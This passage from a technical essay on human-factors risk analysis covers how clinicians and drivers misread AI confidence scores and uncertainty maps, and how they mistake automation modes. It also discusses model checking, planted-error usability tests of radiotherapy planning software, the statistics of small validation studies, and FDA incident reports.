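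A manufacturer might list the uncertainty map as a risk control for the row "clinician approves a short outline", which seems reasonable if the map draws attention to the right place. In *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation*, a similar map for breast radiotherapy showed the most uncertainty at the upper and lower ends of the treatment target, where clinicians also tend to disagree. The short outline in the running case is wrong at one of these ends.

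But the map is also a new output that users can misread, so it needs its own rows.

| Possible use error | Reason to expect it |
|---|---|
| Clinician leaves a wrong edge alone because the map indicates low uncertainty | Rogowski and colleagues recorded 50% fewer prostate edits in such areas |
| Trainee does not correct an error outside the coloured region | One drawback reported in the same study was that inexperienced specialists might hesitate to do so |
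| Clinician extends a correct outline to take in an uncertain area | In one of the study's rectum cases, a specialist added an uncertain area on the second round |
| Clinician rechecks a good outline and runs out of time for others | Lester and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty could cause unnecessary double-checks |

The first of these errors is especially likely when all ten versions of the model make the same mistake. Any two versions were trained on mostly the same patients, so they can agree closely on an edge that is a centimetre too high. The map would then show low uncertainty, and the clinician might take this as evidence that the edge is right.

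### Checking only below a threshold

Confidence scores can also determine which outputs people check. In their Emergo by UL summary, Henry and Forton (2026) conclude from the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that manufacturers will need to consider controls such as displaying confidence and requiring users to check the AI's work when confidence falls below a threshold.

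A rule to check outputs below a confidence threshold appeals to a clinician with thirty organs to review in ten minutes. But it also suggests that outputs above the threshold are safe to skip, and some of those will be wrong too.

*MedJev* (2026), which describes a model for classifying medical images, gives figures for this trade-off. The model was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test cases overall and on 92.67% of the most confident 14.4%. If a clinic left only those most confident cases unchecked, the model would be wrong on about 380 of the roughly 5,200 unchecked cases. That is under 3% of all its errors, so a person would review nearly all of the errors but would have to check almost 86% of the cases. A lower confidence threshold would save more work but leave more errors unchecked.

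This model was fairly well calibrated (an ECE of 6.18%), but the approach can fail completely with others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on photographs of skin conditions. Their average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and hardly varied between cases that dermatologists found easy and difficult. A rule to refer low-confidence cases would miss the difficult ones, so the study advises clinics against relying on one with these models.

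People who check only outputs below a confidence threshold see the model at its worst and may come to distrust it, a risk that Iuzzolino and colleagues raise for people who train classifiers. Also, nobody would notice if the confident outputs were getting worse.

Some manufacturers go further and hide doubtful outputs. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) explains that this assumes that when the model abstains, people decide as they would have without it. The rise in false negatives mentioned earlier suggests that they do not always, perhaps because some clinicians find a missing output mildly reassuring.

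A confidence threshold is more useful for adding checks than for removing them. The software could require a full redraw of the doubtful part of an outline, keep a quick check for everything else, and send a random sample of confident outlines for careful review. The analyst should list wrong outlines above and below the threshold in separate FMEA rows. A team that averages them might give a detection score of 4, when the score above the threshold should be 10 if nobody checks those outlines.

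### Fixed misunderstandings and shifting scores

A use FMEA handles the four misreadings above well, because each is a stable mistake that testers can look for, with a cause that the designer can change. Testers can use a knowledge task, such as asking clinicians how many of 100 flagged patients have the disease. If many answer 90 when the correct number is about 15, the designer can put the right figure on the screen and the testers can ask again. A simulated session is also worth adding, because some clinicians may answer correctly in a quiet room but still treat every flag as near-certain when they are busy.

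The method works much less well when the meaning of the score changes. Suppose a hospital first uses the flagging model in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model produces 180 true and 80 false flags per 1,000 patients, and the screen correctly shows that 69% of flags are right. The hospital then uses the model on the general population, where 2% have the disease. The screen still shows 69%, but only 15.5% of flags are now right. Every clinician could pass the knowledge test by answering 69% and still greatly overestimate how likely a flag is to be right.

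The row is hard to write because the clinician has read the number as the manufacturer intended, so the failure may not be a use error under the FDA's definition. People analysing the model's own failures may also leave it out, since the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

New equipment and software can have the same effect. If an update raises all of a model's scores slightly, an operator who has learned that anything below 0.7 is usually a false alarm will start investigating more false alarms. Rogowski and colleagues warn that an uncertainty map could make clinicians overconfident if the training outlines came from clinics that draw them differently from the clinic using the model. In their study, local specialists drew all the training outlines.

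Experienced users might notice that a score is wrong for a particular patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, advanced trainees gave wrong AI estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while beginners gave them 3. But a gradual loss of calibration is harder to notice, because each score may look plausible and the problem appears only across many patients.

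The manufacturer or clinic therefore has to measure calibration again at each site, after each update and whenever the mix of patients changes, and remove the score from the screen if it is no longer accurate. For an outlining model, the clinic can check the uncertainty map against clinicians' corrections, which are free and arrive daily, but it also needs some outlines from people who have not seen the map. Clinicians may make fewer corrections where the map indicates low uncertainty, as they seem to have done in the prostate study, so the map could appear accurate partly because they trusted it.

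## Mode confusion as a failure mode

A user can understand every figure on the screen and still be wrong about what the system is doing. For example, a driver may think lane keeping is still steering after it has disengaged. This mode confusion is harder to list in advance than a misread score because it depends on the system's state as well as on the user.

### What a mode is

A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different results in different modes. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give a stricter definition for safety work, in which two states count as different modes only if the system's later behaviour could differ in a way that affects safety. For example, a hidden rule that stops a car from braking counts as a new mode, while a new colour scheme on the dashboard does not.

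The classic research on modes comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as acting in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. Psychologists first studied such errors in word processors and similar devices, which changed mode only when the user told them to. An airliner's autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Sarter and Woods therefore considered the old concept too narrow and wrote about "mode awareness", the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. A pilot who loses mode awareness may press the wrong button or fail to step in.

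The same control can do different things at different moments. Before a crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously set. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection put the autopilot into a descent mode with the engines idling. The autopilot could enter that mode in at least two other ways. The crew discovered what had happened 10 seconds before impact.

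Displays can be just as ambiguous. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a 1992 crash near Strasbourg in which the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display showed "3.3", but the autopilot was in a mode where this meant 3,300 feet per minute, and 87 people died.

Other modes have no name. Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed, and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes this rule. Ford chose it to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual does not specifically mention it. By Bredereke and Lankenau's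 definition, the car enters a different mode at 65 mph, and a driver could own the car for years without knowing that this mode exists.

Professional training does not prevent these problems. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off. During the abort, 65% of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine power, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation correctly, and one was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Of the pilots who made errors, 15% could describe the active modes afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not used it in time. In another test, 14 pilots believed that at least one wrong way to leave the automatic approach mode would work. A cockpit has many more modes than a car, and pilots have much more training than drivers, so these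 rates do not transfer directly to the road.

### A car with three modes

Suppose a car's assistance system can be off, controlling speed, or controlling speed and steering. A cruise button turns on speed control, a steering button turns automatic steering on and off, and the brake pedal turns everything off. The car can also make one change by itself. If the vision model loses the lane markings, automatic steering stops while speed control continues, and a small icon changes from green to grey.

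The driver learned the system by using the buttons and the pedal, and does not know that steering can stop by itself.

| Event | What the car controls | What the driver believes it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the cruise button | Speed | Speed |
| Driver presses the steering button | Speed and steering | Speed and steering |
| Vision model loses the lane markings, and the icon turns grey | Speed | Speed and steering |
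| Road bends to the left | Speed, so the car goes straight on | Speed and steering, so the driver waits for it to turn |

The hazard begins in the third row, where the car controls only speed but the driver believes it is also steering. The driver feels no difference on a straight road, because the car holds its speed and stays roughly in its lane.

A use FMEA could cover this as follows.

| Field | Entry |
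|---|---|
| Task | Take over when steering stops |
| Model output | No lane markings found; steering icon turns grey |
| Possible use error | Driver does not notice the icon change |
| Likely cause | Icon is small and silent; driver does not know that steering can stop by itself |
| Potential harm | Car leaves its lane on a bend and hits another vehicle |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | Tone and vibration in the steering wheel when steering stops; car slows down until the driver steers |
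| Evaluation | Driving simulator, with faded markings before a bend |

This is a good row. The tone and vibration follow Sarter and Woods, who recommended signalling mode changes by sound or touch because the user's eyes are often busy. But only someone who already knows about the automatic transition could write the row. An analyst who listed tasks from the car's controls would write rows for pressing the wrong button or braking late, and would have no reason to write one about an icon. The misuse prompts in ISO 21448 might lead the team to ask whether the driver misunderstands the system, but someone would still have to know what the driver could misunderstand.

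A mixed team that included the vision model's developers would probably think of this transition but might miss what can follow from it. Suppose the markings return, and the driver wants to switch automatic steering off before moving out to pass a cyclist. Because it has already stopped, pressing the button turns it back on. The car then pulls towards the middle of the lane, and towards the cyclist, while the driver believes automatic steering is off.

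### Searching for mismatches

A computer can search for such sequences systematically, using a technique called model checking. The analyst describes the system as a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that move the system between them, and then describes the user's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, in the same way. A program runs the two together through every possible order of events and reports any sequence after which they no longer match.

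The car's three modes and the driver's three possible beliefs make nine pairs. Starting with the car off and the driver knowing it, the search can reach only five of them. The driver is right in three of these, and the other two are the mismatches at the bend and beside the cyclist. Separate "on" and "off" buttons would remove the mismatch beside the cyclist, because pressing "off" would do nothing if steering had already stopped, and the driver's belief would be correct. The mismatch at the bend would remain.

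*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrates the method on an incident from a NASA simulator study. A captain had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. Near that height, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which cancelled the stored instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, so nothing remained to end the climb. The aircraft reached about 5,500 feet, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm."

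Rushby assumed a pilot who believes that the instruction to stop stays in force until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. He then entered a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand. The program found a surprise they had not reported, in which a pilot who pauses the climb cancels the instruction to stop. Correcting this led to another surprise, and it took one more change before the program reported no errors. Rushby did not claim his description matched the real autopilot, but the episode is a good reason to repeat the search after every repair.

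Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot who looks at an indicator light before each action. The program found no surprises, because he required the pilot's belief to be correct only after the pilot acted. That requirement would be too lenient for lane keeping, where the danger arises while the driver does nothing. An analyst who adapts the method for drivers should look for mismatches at every moment.

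Bredereke and Lankenau applied model checking to a real product, a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user holds the joystick. Just writing down what the user could see revealed that the chair might react to an obstacle behind the user, who would not know why it had changed course. The model checker then found two confusions that were new to the researchers. In one, the user believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped, but they could stay turned.

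The search takes little computing, but writing the descriptions takes work. The wheelchair needed about 720 lines of formal specification, and the search covered some 100,000 states. Nobody had written down the chair's requirements, so the researchers had to reconstruct its behaviour from the source code. They also had to simplify that behaviour, for example by reducing the range of speeds to three values. For a machine-learning model, the analyst would treat "loses the lane markings" as an event that can happen at any time, without describing the neural network. The search can then show what might follow, but not how often it would happen.

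The method's weak point is that someone has to assume what the user's mental model is. For the wheelchair, the "user" was Lankenau, who had seen the source code and could write out his beliefs in formal notation. The program proved that no confusions remained, but the proof holds only for him and only while his beliefs stay the same. The researchers had resolved the confusion about the wheels by correcting his belief. For a product with thousands of users, correcting beliefs would mean relying on training.

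Rushby answers that analysts need only a plausible mental model, such as one taken from training materials. If a belief that follows from the manual leads to a dangerous mismatch, the design or the manual needs to change, regardless of who holds the belief. This argument is convincing when the search finds a dangerous mismatch, but finding none is much less reassuring because real users may hold beliefs that nobody modeled. Rushby also acknowledged that his approach does not cover excessive demands on people's attention. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the search with simulation to draw on the strengths of both.

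### Confusion and inattention in crashes

Mode confusion and inattention can lead to the same collision. A confused driver may watch a bend approach and wait for the car to turn, while an inattentive driver may know that the car has stopped steering but be reading a message. A clearer signal could help the confused driver, but the inattentive driver needs a prompt to look back at the road.

Distraction and mode confusion overlap. Bredereke and Lankenau count failures of observation, including those due to distraction, among the causes of mode confusion. The other causes are wrong knowledge of the machine, oversimplifying that knowledge, and lapses of memory or reasoning. A driver who misses the grey icon while looking at a phone is both distracted and confused. Confusion can also encourage distraction, since a driver who believes the car will brake for anything has less reason to look up.

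The NTSB's 2026 report covers two 2024 crashes in which Fords using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Both cars were travelling at more than 72 mph, so their cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB nevertheless did not name mode confusion as a cause. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, distraction and overreliance.

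The data from San Antonio support this finding. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds and at the central screen for much longer. The car did not warn him, because its distraction timer restarted whenever he glanced at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert, and each time he had his hands on the wheel within two seconds. He could evidently follow a mode change when the car announced it.

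We cannot tell from his quick responses whether he knew about the 65 mph rule. If he did not, he may have felt safer looking at the screen than he should have. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with a mode problem, which an analysis of failed components would not have found, because the cruise control followed a rule that Ford had chosen.

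A crash in Texas, in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, is harder to classify. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver assistance. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, adds that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, is also investigating. The driver might have mistaken the accelerator for the brake or believed that the car would still stop itself. Only the second would be mode confusion, and the pedal position doesn't show which happened.

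Other recent cases reveal even less about what drivers believed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and reports that Tesla redacted the reasons. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Repeated crashes into stopped vehicles justify an FMEA row, but they do not establish whether the drivers misunderstood the system or were simply not watching.

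The NTSB wants regulators to require cars with partial automation to record when the system is available and engaged, when it blocks activation, and what alerts it gives. These records would fill in the middle column of the driving example, but investigators would still need to interview drivers to fill in the last column.

### Changes behind an unchanged screen

Mode problems also occur outside vehicles. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* mentions accidents and incidents with high-technology medical systems as well as aircraft. With machine learning, a software update can leave the user with beliefs that match the old version, even if no mode changes during use.

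For example, if an update builds a safety margin into the tumour outline, a clinician who still adds the usual manual margin applies it twice. For a spherical tumour 4 cm across with an intended margin of 5 mm, the second margin increases the volume from about 65 to about 113 cubic centimetres, or by 73%.

The opposite error is possible if the clinic updates its workstations one at a time. A clinician used to the new version will stop adding a margin, and may then review a patient on a workstation that still runs the old version, leaving the tumour with no margin.

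In the control room, the hidden change might be a threshold. Suppose the software hides alarms that score below 0.3. An engineer raises the threshold to 0.6 during maintenance, when the sensors produce many false alarms, and forgets to lower it again. A real gas leak that scores 0.5 will now stay off the list, and the operator will still take an empty list to mean that nothing scored 0.3 or higher. That belief becomes wrong as soon as the engineer changes the setting, but the error may go unnoticed until a leak occurs.

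Rushby suggested checking a mental model of one aircraft against the actual behaviour of another, to find out what pilots need to learn when they switch. Manufacturers could do the same for updates, treating the old version as the user's mental model and the new version as the machine. This check would find the doubled margin and the changed cut-off if someone had described both versions accurately. The designer could then draw the margin as a separate dashed line and display the current cut-off above the alarm list.

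The search would not help with an update that only changes which tumours the model misses, because such an update adds no state or transition for the program to find. The manufacturer would have to measure the model's errors again.

### Using modes as FMEA rows

A defender of use FMEA could reply that the analyst should make each mode a row, and the team would ask what happens if the user believes the system is in a different mode. This is a good suggestion, because the three-mode car has only six possible mismatches and a team could discuss them all in an hour without formal notation. It would find the mismatch at the bend, and probably the one beside the cyclist.

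Such rows are enough when the system has few modes, the team has a complete list of what switches between them, and people can trace each control's effects by hand. The outlining software probably meets these conditions. A few rows for "clinician believes the previous version is running" could cover an update, as long as the developers disclose every change in what the model draws.

BlueCruise is a harder case. Its named modes are hands-free and hands-required, but the 65 mph rule applies in both, so a team that wrote one row for each named mode could easily miss it. The driver can also turn automatic emergency braking on or off and choose between ordinary cruise control and a version that accounts for speed limits. The named modes, the two settings and the 65 mph boundary give 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so there are 240 ways to mistake one combination for another (16 × 15).

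Most of those mismatches are presumably harmless or impossible to reach, but a list of modes does not show which ones. For a product like this, it would be better to run the search first, then write a use FMEA row for each reachable mismatch that could cause harm, including the events that lead to it. Reducing the number of modes, as Sarter and Woods recommended, would make both the search and the analysis easier.

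## Testing the analysis with planted errors

In hazard testing, the team plants a known error in a realistic task, gives the task to people like the intended users and counts how many catch it. A search for mode mismatches can show that an error is possible, and a scoring session records how likely a team thinks the error is, but neither involves watching anyone use the product.

### Turning a row into a test

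The best rows to test first are those where the harm is severe and the main safeguard is a person checking, because their detection scores are usually guesses. When Nealon and colleagues tested the Radiation Planning Assistant, they planted only errors that had happened before. That keeps a test realistic, but for a new model it would leave out errors nobody has seen yet.

For the short tumour outline, the team would take scans of past patients and cut a centimetre off the lower end of a few outlines. The altered outlines have to look like the model's output, because a clinician who sees a ragged edge may notice the editing and never consider where the tumour ends. Outlines the model actually got wrong are better, if the team has any. The team would then mix the wrong outlines with a larger number of good ones.

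The participants should not know that the cases contain errors. Nealon and colleagues told their participants they were evaluating the system's usability and revealed the errors afterwards.

The team also has to decide beforehand what counts as catching an error. One of Nealon's participants pointed out every planted error aloud, was then distracted, and approved all the cases anyway. This person caught every error if the team scores what reviewers say, but none if it scores what they approve. The FDA wants manufacturers to define successful performance of each task before the test begins. A safety analysis should probably score the approval, because an approved plan goes ahead whatever the reviewer said about it.

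False alarms need counting too. A clinician who rejected every outline would catch every planted error, and would be no use to the clinic.

### Formative tests, validation and reader studies

Teams can plant errors in three kinds of study, which answer different questions.

| | Formative test | Summative validation | Controlled reader study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should we change? | Can intended users work safely with the final design? | How does the model's output change people's decisions? |
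| Product | Prototype | Final version | Any fixed version |
| Comparison | None needed | None needed | The same cases without the output |

In a formative test, testers may interrupt participants, ask them questions and have them think aloud. The FDA warns manufacturers that such a test can lead them to overestimate or underestimate how common a problem is, because the participants may be unusually careful or well trained and the prototype may differ from the final design.

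Validation is stricter. The FDA expects it to cover all critical tasks, including rare ones if an error could do serious harm. Participants may not think aloud, because people do not do so in ordinary use, and the test has to take place some time after their training, because people forget what they learned. The results should show no remaining error that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent. If they show one, the manufacturer cannot simply promise clearer instructions or more training, and has to produce data showing that the change works. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026 but did not change its expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). How much of this evidence a manufacturer has to submit depends on risk, under separate guidance that the FDA (2026) finalised in May.

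A controlled reader study adds an unaided arm, in which people judge the same cases without the model's output, as in the mammography experiments by Alberdi's and Taib's teams.

The choice of measure matters as much as including an unaided arm. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared outlines that physicians drew by hand with ones they adjusted from an AI draft. The adjusted outlines were more consistent, both between physicians and when the same physician repeated the work. But the outlines would also agree if every physician left the same short edge uncorrected. To test whether physicians catch the model's mistakes, a study needs drafts with known errors and a trusted outline to compare the adjusted ones with.

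### Residents, therapists and physicists

Nealon and colleagues ran a formative test with three groups of staff, each at a different step of the planning software. Over video call, each participant watched a training video, shared their screen and reviewed a set of cases, voicing any concerns as they went.

The first step uses a form that lists the patient's prescription and the regions to treat. Four radiation oncology residents from four US academic centres compared ten forms with the original prescriptions. One form had the wrong dose, and another had the wrong lymph node regions for a head and neck cancer. All four residents caught the wrong dose, but two missed the wrong regions, so the group caught 6 of 8 errors (75%). They said the regions were listed so densely that mistakes were easy to overlook. The team rearranged the list to separate the body's left and right sides. Five other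 residents then checked the same ten cases and caught every error.

New reviewers were essential because the first four already knew where the errors were. But the sample was small. If the new layout made no difference and two of the nine residents were going to miss the wrong regions anyway, the chance that both were in the first group would be one in six. The change is still easy to defend because it addressed a cause that users had described and all five new residents preferred it.

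At the second step, five radiation therapists, who take the scans and deliver the treatment, each reviewed 15 scans with three errors among them (a cut-off scan, a misplaced isocentre and a misplaced field-edge point). They answered six yes-or-no questions about each scan in the software, where a single "no" blocks the scan. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth also noticed all three but approved the scans anyway.

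The paper gives two figures for this step. Its table lists one catch out of three for the fifth therapist, which brings the total to 13 of 15, or 87%. The abstract gives 83%, but no whole number of catches out of 15 equals that percentage. If the fifth therapist approved every scan, as the text reports, a strict count would be 12 of 15, or 80%.

The third step is closest to the running case. Physicists uploaded the final outlines, matched each one to a name in the software, and reviewed a PDF of every slice before approving them. The researchers had deleted ten slices from one target outline and one whole side of another. The first physicist caught one of the two errors. This session also exposed a software bug: the report marked the outlines as unedited even though slices were missing. The team stopped the test and fixed the bug. It also dropped the one-sided outline, since judging a target's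 shape was the physician's job. The team then restarted testing with five patients and the missing slices as the only planted error. Every physicist overlooked it, although the repaired report should have warned them about a large edit.

The physicists explained that they had seen the step as paperwork needed to move the plan along, and that they were not used to being responsible for outlines. Some did not feel comfortable questioning the software or the physicians. They also found the PDF overwhelmingly long. A use FMEA could therefore list "Physicist reviews outlines" as a risk control for years without anyone reviewing the outlines.

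Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate their performance. The physicists rated their confidence in the task at 4 out of 5 on average, and the only one of the first four residents to give a 5 had missed an error. Asking users whether they would notice a mistake therefore cannot replace testing them with planted errors.

### The scores against the results

The next table sets the team's detection scores, in which 10 means hardest to notice, beside what happened.

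| Planted error | Detection score | Reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target region on the form | 2 | 2 of 4, then 5 of 5 after the redesign |
| Wrong prescription on the form | 3 | 4 of 4, then 5 of 5 |
| Misplaced isocentre | 3 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Misplaced field-edge point | 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Slices missing from an outline | 5 | None after the restart |
| Target outline wrong | 6 | One physicist saw it before the team withdrew it |
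| Scan cuts off part of the patient | 8 | At least 4 of 5 |

The scores were poor predictors of which errors people would catch. Nearly everyone caught the error the team had expected to be hardest to notice, while half of the first residents missed the one it had expected to be easiest. The field-edge point and the missing slices had the same score but opposite results.

Three physicists took part after the restart, and all three missed the error. A detection score of 5 on the AAPM scale means that about 2% of errors go unnoticed. If that were true, the chance of three independent reviewers all missing the error would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The test is therefore large enough to reject the score, but it is much too small to estimate a new one, because even if physicists caught 63% of such errors, three in a row would still miss one 5% of the time.

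The team's score may have assumed that a radiation oncologist would catch the error later. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the clinic should not treat the physicists' step as a quality check, and that oncologists must review the outlines thoroughly before approving the plan. They intend to remind users of this and, before the software reaches clinics, to test the whole workflow, including the oncologists' review, which has not yet been tested.

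### Wrong margins in automated prostate plans

Court and colleagues (2026) planted errors earlier in the process. They used a prototype of the same software in which a user enters the prescription and the safety margin around each target, and the software outlines and plans everything else. If the margin is too small, the model can outline the prostate perfectly and still produce a plan for too small a target. They entered a margin of 3 mm in all directions, where the clinic's rules called for 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere. The minimum dose reaching 98% of the correct prostate target fell from a median of 59.0 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to 56.2, below the required 57.

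The five physicists had between three months' and ten years' experience. They reviewed the 20 plans in their usual software, assuming that a physician had already reviewed them. Five of the plans contained planted errors. Half of the patients were chosen for their difficult anatomy, which gave the reviewers other problems to find. The instructions did not mention checklists, to avoid revealing that margins were the target.

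The physicists never questioned a correct prescription, but the details do not quite support the reported catch rate of 80% for wrong ones. The text describes one wrong prescription in the first ten plans and two in the second ten, whereas the table of cases lists one in each. Four of the five physicists caught the error in the first set, and three caught the error or errors in the second. If there were two wrong prescriptions in total, the physicists made 7 catches out of a possible 10, or 70%. If there were three, they made 10 to 12 out of 15, or 67% to 80%, depending on how many of the other two physicists caught one of the two errors in the second set. The reported 80% is therefore the highest rate consistent with these details. At 70%, the detection score would rise from about 9 to 10, the worst on the scale.

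Four of the plans had wrong margins. The two physicists who ignored margins missed all four. The three who caught all four also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct margins, so only 12 of their 43 flags were right. In a clinic where only one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even the most accurate of the three would raise about 37 false alarms for every real error.

These false alarms came mostly from how the margins were checked, not from carelessness. Two of the three people measured the margins by hand with an on-screen ruler, which is difficult on a small three-dimensional shape. The third recreated the margins in different planning software, which draws them slightly differently.

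The researchers also tried adding cues. In the second ten plans, they labeled each margin as standard or non-standard in the target's name, but the reviewers seemed to pay little attention to the labels. The two who ignored margins still missed the wrong ones. Three did check margins, and they correctly cleared 11 of 24, compared with 6 of 24 in the first set. Court and colleagues do not regard this as an improvement, and different patients or practice could explain the difference. They also had the physicists review the first ten plans again with a 5 mm reference outline drawn around each target, which did not reduce the false alarms either.

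As a result, the developers are adding default margins for each clinic and an alert that appears when a user changes them. In the use FMEA, the main risk control for this row would change from catching the error to preventing it, which comes first in the ISO 14971 order of priority.

Neither study included a comparison in which the same staff checked plans made by hand. The results therefore cannot show that automation made the reviewers less careful, since physicists may overlook margins in any plan. The cause does not affect whether the check works, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because warning users not to trust the software would achieve little if they never check margins.

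### How much fifteen users can show

The FDA's general minimum for validation is 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If 10% of users would make a particular error, the chance that all 15 avoid it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The error will therefore appear at least once in about 79% of such tests.

| True error rate | Chance of seeing the error at least once among 15 users |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
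| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

If none of the 15 users makes the error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. This limit comes from the same formula. Solving (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05 gives the rate at which all 15 users would avoid the error only 5% of the time. To lower the limit to 1%, the manufacturer would need to test 299 users without a single error.

Testing with 15 people is often enough to find discrete slips, such as letting go of an injector too early. A slip usually comes from a part of the design that every user encounters, so a designer who sees it once knows where to look. The designer can then change the button and test again without knowing the exact rate of the slip.

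Over-reliance is different because nearly everyone will accept some wrong outputs, so the team learns little from seeing it happen once. The team needs to know how often it happens and whether a new design makes it rarer. If 5 of 15 clinicians approve a planted short outline, the estimated rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%. Comparing two designs takes even more people. In the earlier invented example, readers missed 35% of what the model missed when they worked alone and 50% when they worked with its output. A study would need about 170 independent readings in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

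Giving each participant more planted errors improves the estimate of the detection rate less than the larger count suggests. Court's five physicists each had four wrong margins to catch. Three caught all four and two caught none, a detection rate of 60%. Because each physicist's four results were identical, the test gave only five independent observations, one of each person's habit of checking or not checking. The interval for three successes out of five is 15% to 95%, whereas treating all 20 results as independent would give 36% to 81%.

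### How a test session differs from a clinic

Planted errors are much more common than real ones are likely to be. They made up a fifth of the cases in each of Nealon's three groups and a quarter in Court's study. The detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a clinic where errors are rare. Participants who see frequent errors may also learn during the session that the software is unreliable.

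People tend to be careful when they know they are being watched, and a small hint can change what they look for. One of Court's physicists identified no margin problems in the first two rounds but began flagging them in the third, after the issue had come up. This physicist would have passed a test that warned its participants.

Other differences make people perform worse in a test than in routine work. No patient would suffer from a mistake in the session, and the software was unfamiliar. Nealon's physicists were also doing a job that normally belonged to someone else. A test result is therefore not always a best case, though for over-reliance it is safer to assume that it is.

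Trust is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test because it takes time to grow. Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion* explains, but they are a poor substitute for a year of good outputs. Several of Nealon's residents said their confidence in the software would increase with continued use, and the test could not measure how they would check the forms once it had.

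A manufacturer can reduce these problems by recruiting people who already use the product every day and by spreading a few planted errors over many sessions. The FDA accepts validation in actual use where simulation is inadequate. For example, a clinic could plant one short outline a month in the ordinary queue, using a past patient's scan and a block that stops the case from reaching the treatment machine. Collecting enough results for a precise rate would take years, but each result would come from a clinician doing routine work.

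### Reports from real use

Incident reports describe errors that nobody planted. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries involving their devices, and about malfunctions that could cause either. Clinicians may report voluntarily. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 of these reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, covering devices with machine-learning or other AI functions from 2010 to 2023. Many reports lacked basic details, and such gaps were more common than in reports about medical devices in general.

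| Missing detail | AI device reports | All device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

An analyst can rarely tell from these reports whether a tired specialist or a new trainee approved an outline. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the AI reports are malfunctions. A clinician's approval of a wrong outline does not fit well into any of these categories. Even the death category is unreliable, because relatives in both reported deaths saw no link to the device.

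Finding the relevant reports also takes a lot of work. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening reports by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a standard scheme with 27 main categories of device problem, which puts AI in the same category as all other software.

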